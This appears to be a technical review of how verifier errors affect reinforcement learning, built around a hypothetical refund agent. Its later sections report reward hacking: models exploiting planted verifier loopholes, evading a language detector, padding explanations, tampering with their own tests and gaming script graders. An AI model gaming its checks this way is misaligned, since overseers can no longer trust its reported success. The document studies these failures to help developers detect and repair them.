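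One condition used exactly the refund verifier's error rates. In it, the model gained 5.8 points, about 73% of the 8.0 it gained with clean verdicts. This fits the claim that errors slow learning ("rate"), but it can't confirm that they leave the final result unchanged ("not fate"), because training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended.

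### Whether wrong acceptances or wrong rejections cost more

The two conditions with a J of 0.3 had the same total error, but the model learned more from the verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs than from the one that accepted 70% of wrong ones. The late-stage formula above gives the opposite order, with failures declining faster under the verifier that never rejects a correct program.

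The advantage gap offers a better explanation, because this model was far from the late stage. Suppose it started with a 13% chance of solving each problem. The verifier with only false negatives then accepts about 4% of attempts, all of them correct, and the gap is 1.55. The verifier with only false positives accepts 74% of attempts, most of them wrong, and the gap is 0.68. By the same formula, the verifier with only false positives has the larger gap once the agent succeeds more than half the time. By this reasoning, if errors are random, a developer should worry more about false positives while the agent is weak and more about false negatives once it is strong.

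Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, in a grid of 25 combinations, but their design can't show which kind of error is worse. For each group of attempts, they randomly decided whether to turn all passes into failures and, separately, whether to turn all failures into passes. If only one of these happened, every attempt in the group got the same reward, and the model learned nothing about correctness from that group. If both happened, the advantages reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of each outcome.

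### Flipping whole groups at once

Plesner and colleagues' main experiments produced the most encouraging results for imperfect verifiers. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, the set of short Python problems, using 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed, with a penalty of 0.25 for an answer that contains no code block. The researchers flipped test results in four patterns:

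- each test result of each attempt separately;
- all the results of one attempt together;
- one test's results across all 16 attempts at a problem;
- every result of every attempt at a problem.

They drew new flips each time a problem came up again. Most of the repeated runs used the last pattern, in which the verdicts in a group are either all correct or all reversed. The scores below are averages of results on the unflipped tests at two fixed points late in training.

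| Groups flipped | J | Validation score | Difference from clean (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

Observed losses stayed within 1 point up to 20% noise and reached about 2 points at 30%. But the intervals are wide, and at 20% noise they include a loss of nearly 3 points. They also reflect only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so a different set of problems would add more uncertainty. Plesner and colleagues therefore decline to name a safe error rate.

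Flipping a whole group is a mild kind of noise, for a reason that takes two lines of algebra. Turning every reward r into 1 − r reverses the order of the attempts and leaves the distances between them unchanged, so every advantage A becomes −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

Both error rates equal p here, so 1 − 2p is J again. At 20% noise, the model gets on average 60% of the correct push in exactly the correct direction. And if all 16 attempts deserve the same reward, they still share one after the flip, so a group that should teach nothing goes on teaching nothing. (The unflipped penalty for missing code complicates this slightly in groups where some attempts lack code.)

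Separate flips can create a false contrast, as when the verifier wrongly accepts one attempt in a group of failures. Consistent with this, the final score with 10% noise was 0.883 when whole groups flipped and 0.863 when single attempts did, against 0.884 with clean rewards. It was 0.852 when single test results flipped. The last two figures come from two runs each, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps. A real verifier that gets one refund wrong and the next one right makes errors more like the separate flips, so the developer of the refund agent shouldn't count on losses as small as those from whole-group flips.

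Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed in more than their error rates. But this divergence between reward and true score doesn't fit the theory of random errors with a positive J, and it suggests that the model had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

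### Where more computing did not close the gap

If noise only slows learning, more computing should make up for it. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, using GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. They trained two very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, for one pass over the problems. They tried every combination of six false positive rates and six false negative rates from 0% to 50%, each with 8, 16 and 32 attempts per problem. They conclude that the accuracy gap caused by noise persists with more attempts, and that reducing false negatives helps more than adding computing.

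The published numbers support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. The researchers summarized the 108 runs for each model by fitting an equation in which every doubling of the attempts adds the same amount at every noise level, 3.4 points for the larger model. Such an equation can't show a gap closing, whatever the data look like. In a further set of runs, with equal error rates and 4 to 64 attempts, the larger model did better with 30% noise and 64 attempts than with clean verdicts and 4 attempts. Extra attempts can therefore compensate for noise, but in this comparison that took 16 times as many attempts.

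The fitted equation for the larger model also turns out to depend almost entirely on the sum of the two error rates, and so on J, just as Rad and colleagues' theory would have it. Written with x for the FPR and y for the FNR, the part that describes the noise is

$$0.565x + 0.577y - 0.936x^2 - 1.978xy - 1.052y^2 \approx 0.57(1-J) - 0.99(1-J)^2$$

Under this equation, noisy training gives higher accuracy than clean training, by up to 8 points, when J is between about 0.4 and 1. Below that range it gives lower accuracy, by about 18 points at a J of 0.2. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that a moderate rate of false positives may help by making the model less likely to fit its rewards too closely, though they advise caution about the exact optimum. A simpler possibility is that accuracy stays roughly flat as J falls and then drops steeply, and that a smooth quadratic curve overshoots in the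 flat part. One run per condition is too few to tell which explanation is right.

The claim about false negatives is similarly shaky. For the larger model, the equation gives nearly the same result for 30% false positives alone as for 30% false negatives alone. For the smaller model, it gives a 6-point loss from the false positives and a 2-point loss from the false negatives. After clean training, the smaller model solved roughly 40% to 50% of problems and the larger one 60% to 70%, so the two models at least differ in the direction that the advantage gap predicts.

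### What a penalty for drifting does

Mitsuhashi and colleagues' setup also broke one of the theory's assumptions by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point, as many developers do. The penalty is a coefficient β multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's outputs have shifted. Training settles where the reward's push to change the model balances this penalty. A noisy verifier weakens that push, so the model ends up closer to its starting point.

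Rad and colleagues derive such a balance point themselves, and El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that it is always lower with noise than without, however long training lasts. It is still better than the starting model as long as J is positive. In their version, leaving out a tiny constant, training settles where

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{a_0}{1-a_0} \times e^{\,\text{gap}/\beta}$$

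where a₀ is the chance of success before training and the gap is the one from the start of this section, J/σ. With an oracle, the gap grows without limit as failures disappear, which overwhelms the penalty. With the refund verifier, it can't rise above 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, because the wrong rejections keep the standard deviation from shrinking. If β is 1, the refund agent starts at 60% and settles at about 91%, where an oracle would have taken it to nearly 100%.

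With a penalty, then, noise does change the final result of training, but the size of the effect depends heavily on β. Gupta and Joshi cite the penalty in explaining why longer training need not recover the loss. At a β of 0.01, the value in the GSM8K study, the formula puts the refund agent very close to 100% with either verifier. The formula treats each task separately and assumes that training reaches the balance point, so a real model, which learns thousands of tasks with the same parameters, may lose more. Even so, a penalty that small is probably not the main reason for the gaps on GSM8K.

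El Mansouri and colleagues' own experiments combined a penalty with a fixed number of passes. According to Gupta and Joshi, random flips in this setup lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The setup left out clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much one update can change the probability of any word. When the researchers restored clipping in a short test, the score with random flips rose by about 6 points, so some of the loss came from leaving it out.

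### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how long each group trained and what it flipped.

| | Passes over the training problems | What flips together | KL penalty | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | 2 | One attempt | None | 5 |
| Plesner and colleagues, main runs | About 33 | All attempts at a problem | None | 3–6 |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues | 1 | One attempt | 0.01 | 1 |

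The number of passes is probably the most important difference. Plesner and colleagues' model saw each problem about 33 times, with new flips each time, so the errors could average out and a model slowed by them had time to catch up. In a single pass, a problem with unlucky flips is never graded again. Rad and colleagues' theory describes where training ends up, and a model that has seen each problem only once or twice may still be far from that point.

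More attempts per problem are also a poor substitute for more steps. The number of attempts doesn't appear in Rad and colleagues' equation. Extra attempts make each update more accurate, but they don't change its average size, which J reduces. Mitsuhashi and colleagues varied the number of attempts but used only one pass, because the training reward levelled off before the pass ended. That levelling off is some evidence against a simple shortage of steps, but their learning curves also show that noisier runs took considerably more steps to reach their final level, as the theory predicts. None of the three studies tested the same noise with no penalty and many more passes, which would decide the matter.

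Models also differ in ways that J doesn't capture. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards of whole questions. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

A J of 0.7 therefore looks workable for the refund agent if the errors really are random. The developer should expect training to take more steps than it would with an oracle, and should keep any KL penalty small. Corrections that use the measured error rates, such as those of Cai and colleagues, can reduce this slowdown.

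### When random rewards seemed to help

At a J of 0, the verdicts carry no information, so in theory the model should learn nothing. But by Gupta and Joshi's account, when Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with randomly assigned rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

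Researchers have offered three explanations. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a word's probability cancel on average, but clipping removes some of them and upsets the balance. With a limit of 20% per update, a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while the limit never restricts a word at 90%, because a 20% rise would take it past 100%. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of program code, which seems to help it on such problems, and random rewards may simply have strengthened this habit. Plesner and colleagues confirm algebraically that clipping leaves a net push even when half of all groups flip, but they don't show that the push is large or helpful.

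Others suspect contamination, that is, that the benchmark's problems were in the model's training data. When researchers showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If the model had memorized many of the answers, almost any training might have helped it produce them. This would also explain why the gain faded on the newer AIME problems.

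The remaining explanation is that strong models can improve under a wide range of rewards. Its supporters calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach anything. They also report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, which are hard to explain by Qwen's training data alone. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) provides some indirect support. Qwen2.5-Math was trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, and a Llama model given further training on mathematics came to respond to reinforcement learning much as Qwen does. This suggests that the response depends on what a model has already learned rather than on anything peculiar to Qwen, but more mathematical text could also contain more of the benchmark's problems.

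Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The explanations could all be true. None of them requires the random rewards to contain information about which answers are right, so the result doesn't refute the analysis of J. It does show that a rising score is poor evidence that the verifier is working.

In a milder case from Plesner and colleagues' experiment, half of all groups were flipped, and the model's best score still reached 0.60, up from 0.49 before training. The penalty for leaving out the code block was never flipped, so the model could still learn to format its answers correctly. An agent trained on random verdicts might likewise learn habits that raise its score, such as finishing its replies within the length limit, without getting better at deciding who is owed a refund.

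A developer can check for this by training a second copy of the agent on verdicts decided by coin toss. If that copy gains 5 points and the one trained on the refund verifier's verdicts gains 12, only about 7 of the 12 points are due to the verifier. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report such a baseline, along with results from more than one model family and on benchmarks newer than the model.

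## What happens when the model can exploit the verifier's errors

The policy can't learn to trigger random errors, but many real errors depend on things the policy controls, such as the wording of a reply or the choice of tool calls. If failed episodes with a certain feature reliably earn a reward, training makes that feature more common, and the verifier errs more often as training continues.

### A reply style that spreads

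Suppose the refund verifier is a model judge that accepts every reply written in a certain style. Before training, the agent uses this style in 20 of 1,000 episodes and doesn't issue the refund in any of them. The judge also accepts a random 60 of the other 380 failures, and 540 of the 600 successes. The totals match the usual counts, with an FPR of 20%, an FNR of 10% and a J of 0.7.

A simple way to train the agent is to have it imitate its accepted episodes. In each round, the next version of the agent then produces each kind of episode in proportion to how many of that kind the judge accepted. After n rounds, the shares of successes, styled failures and other failures are in the ratio

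$$0.60 \times 0.90^n \;:\; 0.02 \times 1^n \;:\; 0.38 \times 0.158^n$$

where each number raised to the power n is the judge's acceptance rate for that kind of episode.

| Round | Judge accepts | True success | Styled failures | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 60% | 2% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 83% | 87% | 3% | 37% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 90% | 95% | 4% | 94% | −0.04 |
| 10 | 91% | 91% | 9% | 100% | −0.10 |
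| 30 | 94% | 56% | 44% | 100% | −0.10 |
| 50 | 99% | 13% | 87% | 100% | −0.10 |

Training works well for the first three rounds. The FPR rises sharply during those rounds, but mostly because the ordinary failures disappear and nearly all the remaining failures are styled. After that, styled failures slowly replace successes, because the judge accepts all styled failures but only 90% of successes. If the errors were random, a J of 0.7 would have led to steady improvement, but here J turns negative.

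The judge's acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even a record of every output, verdict and parameter in a training run can't show whether the verifier accepts wrong answers. For example, two shops could have the same agent and the same judge but different refund rules, so that every accepted refund is correct in one shop and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verdicts, so both shops would end up with identical records. Telling them apart requires outside information about correctness, such as an audit of some accepted episodes against the rules.

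If the judge in this example accepted the style only 80% of the time, the successes would outgrow the styled failures. If the agent started with 1 styled episode in 1,000 instead of 20 in 1,000, the styled failures would still overtake the successes, but in round 61 instead of round 33. If some of the styled replies came with a correct refund, the agent would end up writing only styled replies, and its success rate would be the rate those replies had at the start.

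### Planted errors in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment of this kind. They used Reasoning Gym, a library that generates problems with exact answers, to make sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the answers were exact, an oracle could score every attempt alongside the faulty verifier. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four attempts per problem and never repeating a problem. They then tested the models on 500 new problems.

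| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
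| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

The untrained models solved 20.6% and 16.2%. In a delayed run, the true success rate lags behind the ideal run but ends close to it. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls well below the ideal run. In a collapse, it eventually falls, here almost to zero. OLMo's 80.0% fits the "delayed" label only loosely, because it was still 13.5 points below clean training when the run ended.

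Systematic rejections did little damage because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, so its FNR began close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add text that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A policy can avoid rejections this way only if it can change whatever triggers them. For example, if a verifier rejected every refund paid by card, the agent would learn nothing about card refunds.

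Systematic acceptances have the opposite effect, because training steers the policy towards them. When the verifier accepted answers within a tolerance, its FPR rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. From then on, nearly all attempts in a group earned the same reward, and learning stalled. Progress before a plateau may also overstate what a model learned. With less random sampling, the Qwen model solved 53.3% of the problems before any training, not far below the 64.3% it reached when trained with the "Certainly" error.

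The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. However, the experiments used only one arithmetic task, with verifier errors that the researchers designed, and real verifiers may have several interacting faults.

### Why one word stalls training and another ruins it

The two planted words had very different effects because the models worked differently with each one. They put "Certainly" before ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic, but with "python" they wrote code that was never run and made up its output. An agent that invents the result of a tool call fails in much the same way.

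To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a feature t, such as a word, as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

where S_t is the set of outputs with that feature and A*_i is the advantage that an oracle's rewards would give output i. It is positive if outputs with the feature succeed more often than average and negative if they succeed less often. For a refund agent with a 60% success rate, an oracle would give each success an advantage of +0.82 and each failure −1.22. A reply style that always goes with failure therefore has a conditional advantage of −1.22. If 90% of the styled replies came with a correct refund, it would be +0.61.

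The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. Before this training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's outputs. Here are four of the phrases.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
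| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct work until almost everything earned a reward, which produced a plateau. When a phrase's conditional advantage was negative, the result depended on how frequent the phrase was. "Let me verify" disappeared without doing harm, but "reason step by" came to dominate the outputs, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

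Gupta and Joshi summarize the finding as conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The product separates the phrase that caused the collapse from the others, but it doesn't rank the outcomes, since the best result in the table has a slightly negative product. A developer is better off checking separately how often a suspicious feature appears and whether the episodes that contain it tend to succeed.

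Moya and colleagues' theory helps explain why frequency matters. They assume a verifier that never rejects a correct output, and they call the share of accepted outputs that are wrong q. Under idealized training, q grows if and only if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

where s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in which the parameters must move to raise the probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected outputs most quickly. The second term can't be negative and gets larger as q does, so wrong acceptances can feed their own growth. The first term is positive if the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted outputs over correct ones.

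In the simplest case, the policy has one possible output of each kind, with a separate parameter for each, and the condition reduces to q > 1/2. The wrong output takes over only if it already makes up most of the accepted ones, because training strengthens an output more when the policy produces it more often. The imitation rule in the refund simulation leaves out this effect, so it makes a rare style look more dangerous than it would be in this case. But a language model uses the same parameters for everything it writes, so the first term can be positive, and then even rare wrong outputs become more common relative to correct ones. For example, learning to end real refunds with a confident message could increase the probability of sending that message without a refund by a larger proportion than it increases the probability of a real refund.

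### How a lower error rate can do more harm

An initial FPR measures how often the current policy produces failures that the verifier accepts. It doesn't show whether training can make those failures more common, or how they would affect the policy as they spread. In the arithmetic experiment, training with a verifier that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points. The "python" verifier began with a very low FPR, but training with it destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

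The clearest comparison comes from Egashira and colleagues, who halved a verifier's tolerance for approximate answers so that it accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer. The new verifier accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, so its initial FPR is lower, but training went worse than with the original, especially for OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided tolerance systematically pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. Similarly, a refund judge that accepted small overpayments but rejected small underpayments would make fewer errors than one that accepted both, yet it might train the agent to overpay.

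A false positive that works only some of the time is much less dangerous. When the "python" verifier accepted wrong outputs containing that word 80% of the time, training was much slower than normal but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. This fits the refund simulation, in which a style spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than honest successes. By the same logic, wrong rejections make exploitation easier, because they reduce how often honest successes are rewarded.

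The same verifier can also harm one model but not another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. But when the verifier accepted approximate answers, the Qwen model's performance collapsed at most of the tolerances, while the other models' performance plateaued. A developer who has tested a verifier with one model should therefore test it again before training a different one.

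### A test suite with real gaps

The errors in a real test suite are gaps that its writers overlooked. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested how such gaps affect training. Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 MBPP problems, with rewards from either the original tests (about three per problem) or roughly 100 extra tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang registered the main analysis before collecting the data and set 1.5 points as the limit for a harmless loss on new problems.

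The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang used the extra tests to score both models on 292 problems outside the training set. The model trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the other, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower, well within the margin.

The share of rewarded programs that were wrongly accepted also stayed about the same, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no increase, although for one of them the test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

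The models seem to have already been making these mistakes before training. Zhang looked at 11 recurring errors and sampled programs from the untrained models. For nine of the errors, the typical wrong output was at least as common among accepted programs from the untrained models as among those from the trained models. The original tests failed to correct these mistakes, but training didn't teach the models to use them as a strategy.

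The result is only partly reassuring. Both versions of the model improved by less than 3 points on new problems, so the faulty tests had little gain to reduce. The data are consistent with a loss of 0.75 points, which would be a quarter to a half of that gain. The extra tests are also sometimes wrong, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks.

### Answer keys with the model's own mistakes

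Some wrong verdicts come from a wrong answer key, and the effect is worse if the key contains mistakes the model tends to make. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started from a dataset whose answers were supposed to be errors by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They found that many of these answers were correct and removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems. They then trained the same model on mixtures of wrong and correct answers.

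Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than after clean training when 10% of the answer keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. The model trained with all the keys wrong did no better than one rewarded just for putting an answer in the required format. When this model could make several attempts at each problem, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

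On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. The FNR for that question is 100%, so J is negative as soon as the policy sometimes gives the accepted answer. An average over the dataset hides this, because the overall J can still be close to 0.9 if a tenth of the keys are wrong. The wrong keys that Zhu and Kang studied came from the model itself, so it matched them easily, and its average reward on them was 149% higher than on clean data. They describe this as a loop of confirmation bias.

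Wrong keys can also do harm in ways other than agreeing with the model's mistakes. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. GRPO may be part of the reason, because it gives one lucky match among 16 attempts an advantage of almost +3.9, however bad the reasoning behind it.

Human errors also hurt training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. A shop that had its untrained refund agent write the goal records for training tasks would risk both problems, because the records would contain the agent's misreadings of the refund rules.

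### What separates harmless errors from harmful ones

The planted errors and the faulty tests were both systematic, rewarding wrong outputs every time they appeared. The results most likely differed because one kind of error applied more widely than the other.

| Error | What earns the undeserved reward | Where it works | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted word or tolerance | One habit | Every problem | Plateau or collapse |
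| Model's own mistakes in the key | The model's usual wrong answer | Questions with that wrong key | 1.5 to 9.8 points lost |
| Gaps in a test suite | A wrong program for one problem | That problem | 0.20 points lost, within the margin of error |

Every group of attempts reinforces a habit that earns a reward on every problem. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem, however, is useless on the next. In Zhang's most common recurring error, all 55 programs that the audit confirmed as wrong were different, so the model had not learned a fixed trick. Wrong answer keys are in between, because each applies to one question, but the faulty reasoning that leads to the accepted answer can carry over to others.

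The experiments also differed in how much the models could improve. With correct rewards, the arithmetic models improved by 65 to 77 points, so a plateau could reduce their scores by far more than Zhang's models could lose. The arithmetic was also hard for the models at first, while adding a word was easy. No experiment here changes only how widely an error applies, so this explanation remains an inference.

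If this is right, model judges deserve the most suspicion, since the same judge with the same prompt scores every task. Gupta and Joshi describe several experiments in which policies found outputs that a judge accepted regardless of the problem. In one, by Li and colleagues, 5 of 10 training runs on maths collapsed in this way, so one clean run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

A model's earlier training also affects whether it exploits the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could tamper with their own tests. Six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained such tampering. Two of the six began to exploit the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

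### How far this carries to tool-using agents

Nearly all the models in the experiments above write a single answer. Up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers for tool-using agents but no training studies.

The closest later experiment is in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026). Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an agent's action. Ten features describe each case, including the tool, the target and the user's authorization level. Only 124,416 combinations exist, so a program can work out exactly which features decided each case and score the model's explanation against them. The researchers trained the model with various faulty verifiers while this program scored every output.

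One verifier checked only whether the features in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, so adding irrelevant features did not lower the score. After 150 training steps, the verifier's score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. When the oracle provided the reward instead, the true score rose to 0.871 on average. The model trained on the flawed verifier had learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. The harm appeared in all 10 replication runs, clearly in seven, though its size varied. The model exploited a plausible verifier, not one with a planted keyword. However, it wrote only one explanation per case and called no tools.

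*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained tool-calling agents on prompts with added cues, such as formatting tags, that often appeared together with a particular tool. The agents learned to call the tool because of the cue, but only if they could already use that tool reliably. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach shortcuts in tool use. The experiment changed the prompts but not the verifier's verdicts, so it doesn't show how a faulty verifier would affect training.

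Exploitable errors are easy to find in the environments. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports a tool in a medical benchmark that returns a success message without writing anything to the record, and a telecom tool in τ²-bench with one of its required checks switched off. A practitioners' guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), warns that a browser agent will learn to submit forms without doing the requested task if the verifier checks that a form went through but not what the agent entered. Some models exploit such weaknesses without further training. Gupta and Joshi cite tests by Thaman in which 13 leading models exploited script-based graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%.

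The refund agent's final-state check has a similar weakness, because it can't detect whether the customer confirmed. An agent that skips the question can't fail an episode because the customer doesn't reply. The check would therefore accept episodes where the agent doesn't ask slightly more often than episodes where it does, and in the simulation a slight advantage is enough for a behaviour to spread. Skipping the question would also work on every request, which, judging by the evidence from arithmetic, makes it a greater risk than an occasional wrong amount. However, nobody has shown how quickly an agent would learn to skip the question over a long series of tool calls.

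A falling score in such training wouldn't prove that the agent is exploiting its verifier. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites work by Hao and colleagues in which training on multi-step tool use appeared to collapse because of formatting failures, while the ability to use tools stayed intact. To distinguish exploitation from formatting failures, researchers could train an agent in a simulated shop whose checker has a known fault, and also score the same episodes with a complete check of the database and the conversation. Existing simulated shops provide most of what this experiment needs.

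## Repairing a noisy reward

A developer who knows how a verifier errs can fix the verifier, adjust the rewards computed from its verdicts, or add a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers have tested almost every such repair against only one kind of error, so developers should choose a repair based on the kind of error their verifier makes.

| Error | Repair to try first | Main limitation |
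|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key or goal record | Check the records again and correct them | Helps only the tasks that somebody checks |
| Faulty parsing of answers | Fix the parser | New formats keep appearing |
| Gaps in a test suite | Add tests for the worst tasks | New tests may reject correct work |
| Other rejections of correct work | Have a second verifier recheck rejections | Can let in new false positives |
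| Random errors at known rates | Correct the reward or the update | May only change the size of the update |
| Exploitable false positives | Close the loophole | Covers only the tricks already found |

Repairing the verifier itself comes first because it also improves evaluation. A correction applied during training leaves the verifier's errors in place everywhere else it is used.

### Keys, parsers and tests

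Checking the answer keys again was the only remedy for wrong keys that worked in the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed. A developer can start with tasks where several models agree on an answer that contradicts the key. Xu and colleagues found three wrong keys this way while looking for false rejections.

Parsers are often easier to fix. In an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, Xin ran four configurations of widely used maths checkers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on about half of the answers. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle. A developer can run the same test on the refund agent's checker by giving it "40", "40.00", "$40" and "40 dollars". The test should also include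 wrong amounts, since one of the checkers Xin tested accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more.

Test suites take more work to repair, but their faults are concentrated. In Zhang's study of incomplete programming tests, an audit of 16 sampled programs per task predicted where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs. Rajan's automatic repair loop, which ran its fixes in containers, closed the loopholes in 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Developers should still run every new test on a solution known to be correct, because most of the model-written tests in Rajan's study were defective.

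### The backward correction

Some errors remain after these repairs. If they are random and the developer knows their rates, Cai and colleagues offer two ways to correct for them during training. The backward correction estimates the reward that an oracle would have given:

1. Estimate the FPR and the FNR.
2. Sample a group of attempts at a task and collect the verifier's rewards, each 1 or 0.
3. Replace each reward r with the corrected reward below.
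4. Subtract the average corrected reward of the other attempts in the group, divide by a fixed scale, and use the result in place of the usual advantage.

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}} = \frac{r - 0.20}{0.70}$$

For the refund verifier, a reward of 1 becomes 1.143 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.286. The verifier accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, so the average corrected rewards are

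$$\text{success: } 0.9 \times 1.143 + 0.1 \times (-0.286) = 1$$

$$\text{failure: } 0.2 \times 1.143 + 0.8 \times (-0.286) = 0$$

On average, these exactly match the oracle's rewards. But any single episode still gets 1.143 or −0.286, and a wrongly accepted refund now gets a higher reward than before.

The corrected values are 1/J apart, so the gap grows as J falls. If both error rates were 40%, J would be 0.2 and the two values would be 3 and −2. The corrected reward of a failed episode would still average 0, but its variance would be 6, compared with 0.33 for the refund verifier. It would take about 18 times as many episodes to average out the noise to the same level.

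### The forward correction

The forward correction needs only the FNR, which is often easier to measure:

1. Estimate the FNR.
2. Give every accepted attempt a weight equal to the FNR, and every rejected attempt a weight of FNR − 1.
3. Divide by a fixed scale and use the result in place of the advantage.

For the refund verifier the weights are 0.1 and −0.9, with these averages:

$$\text{success: } 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times (-0.9) = 0$$

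$$\text{failure: } 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times (-0.9) = -0.7$$

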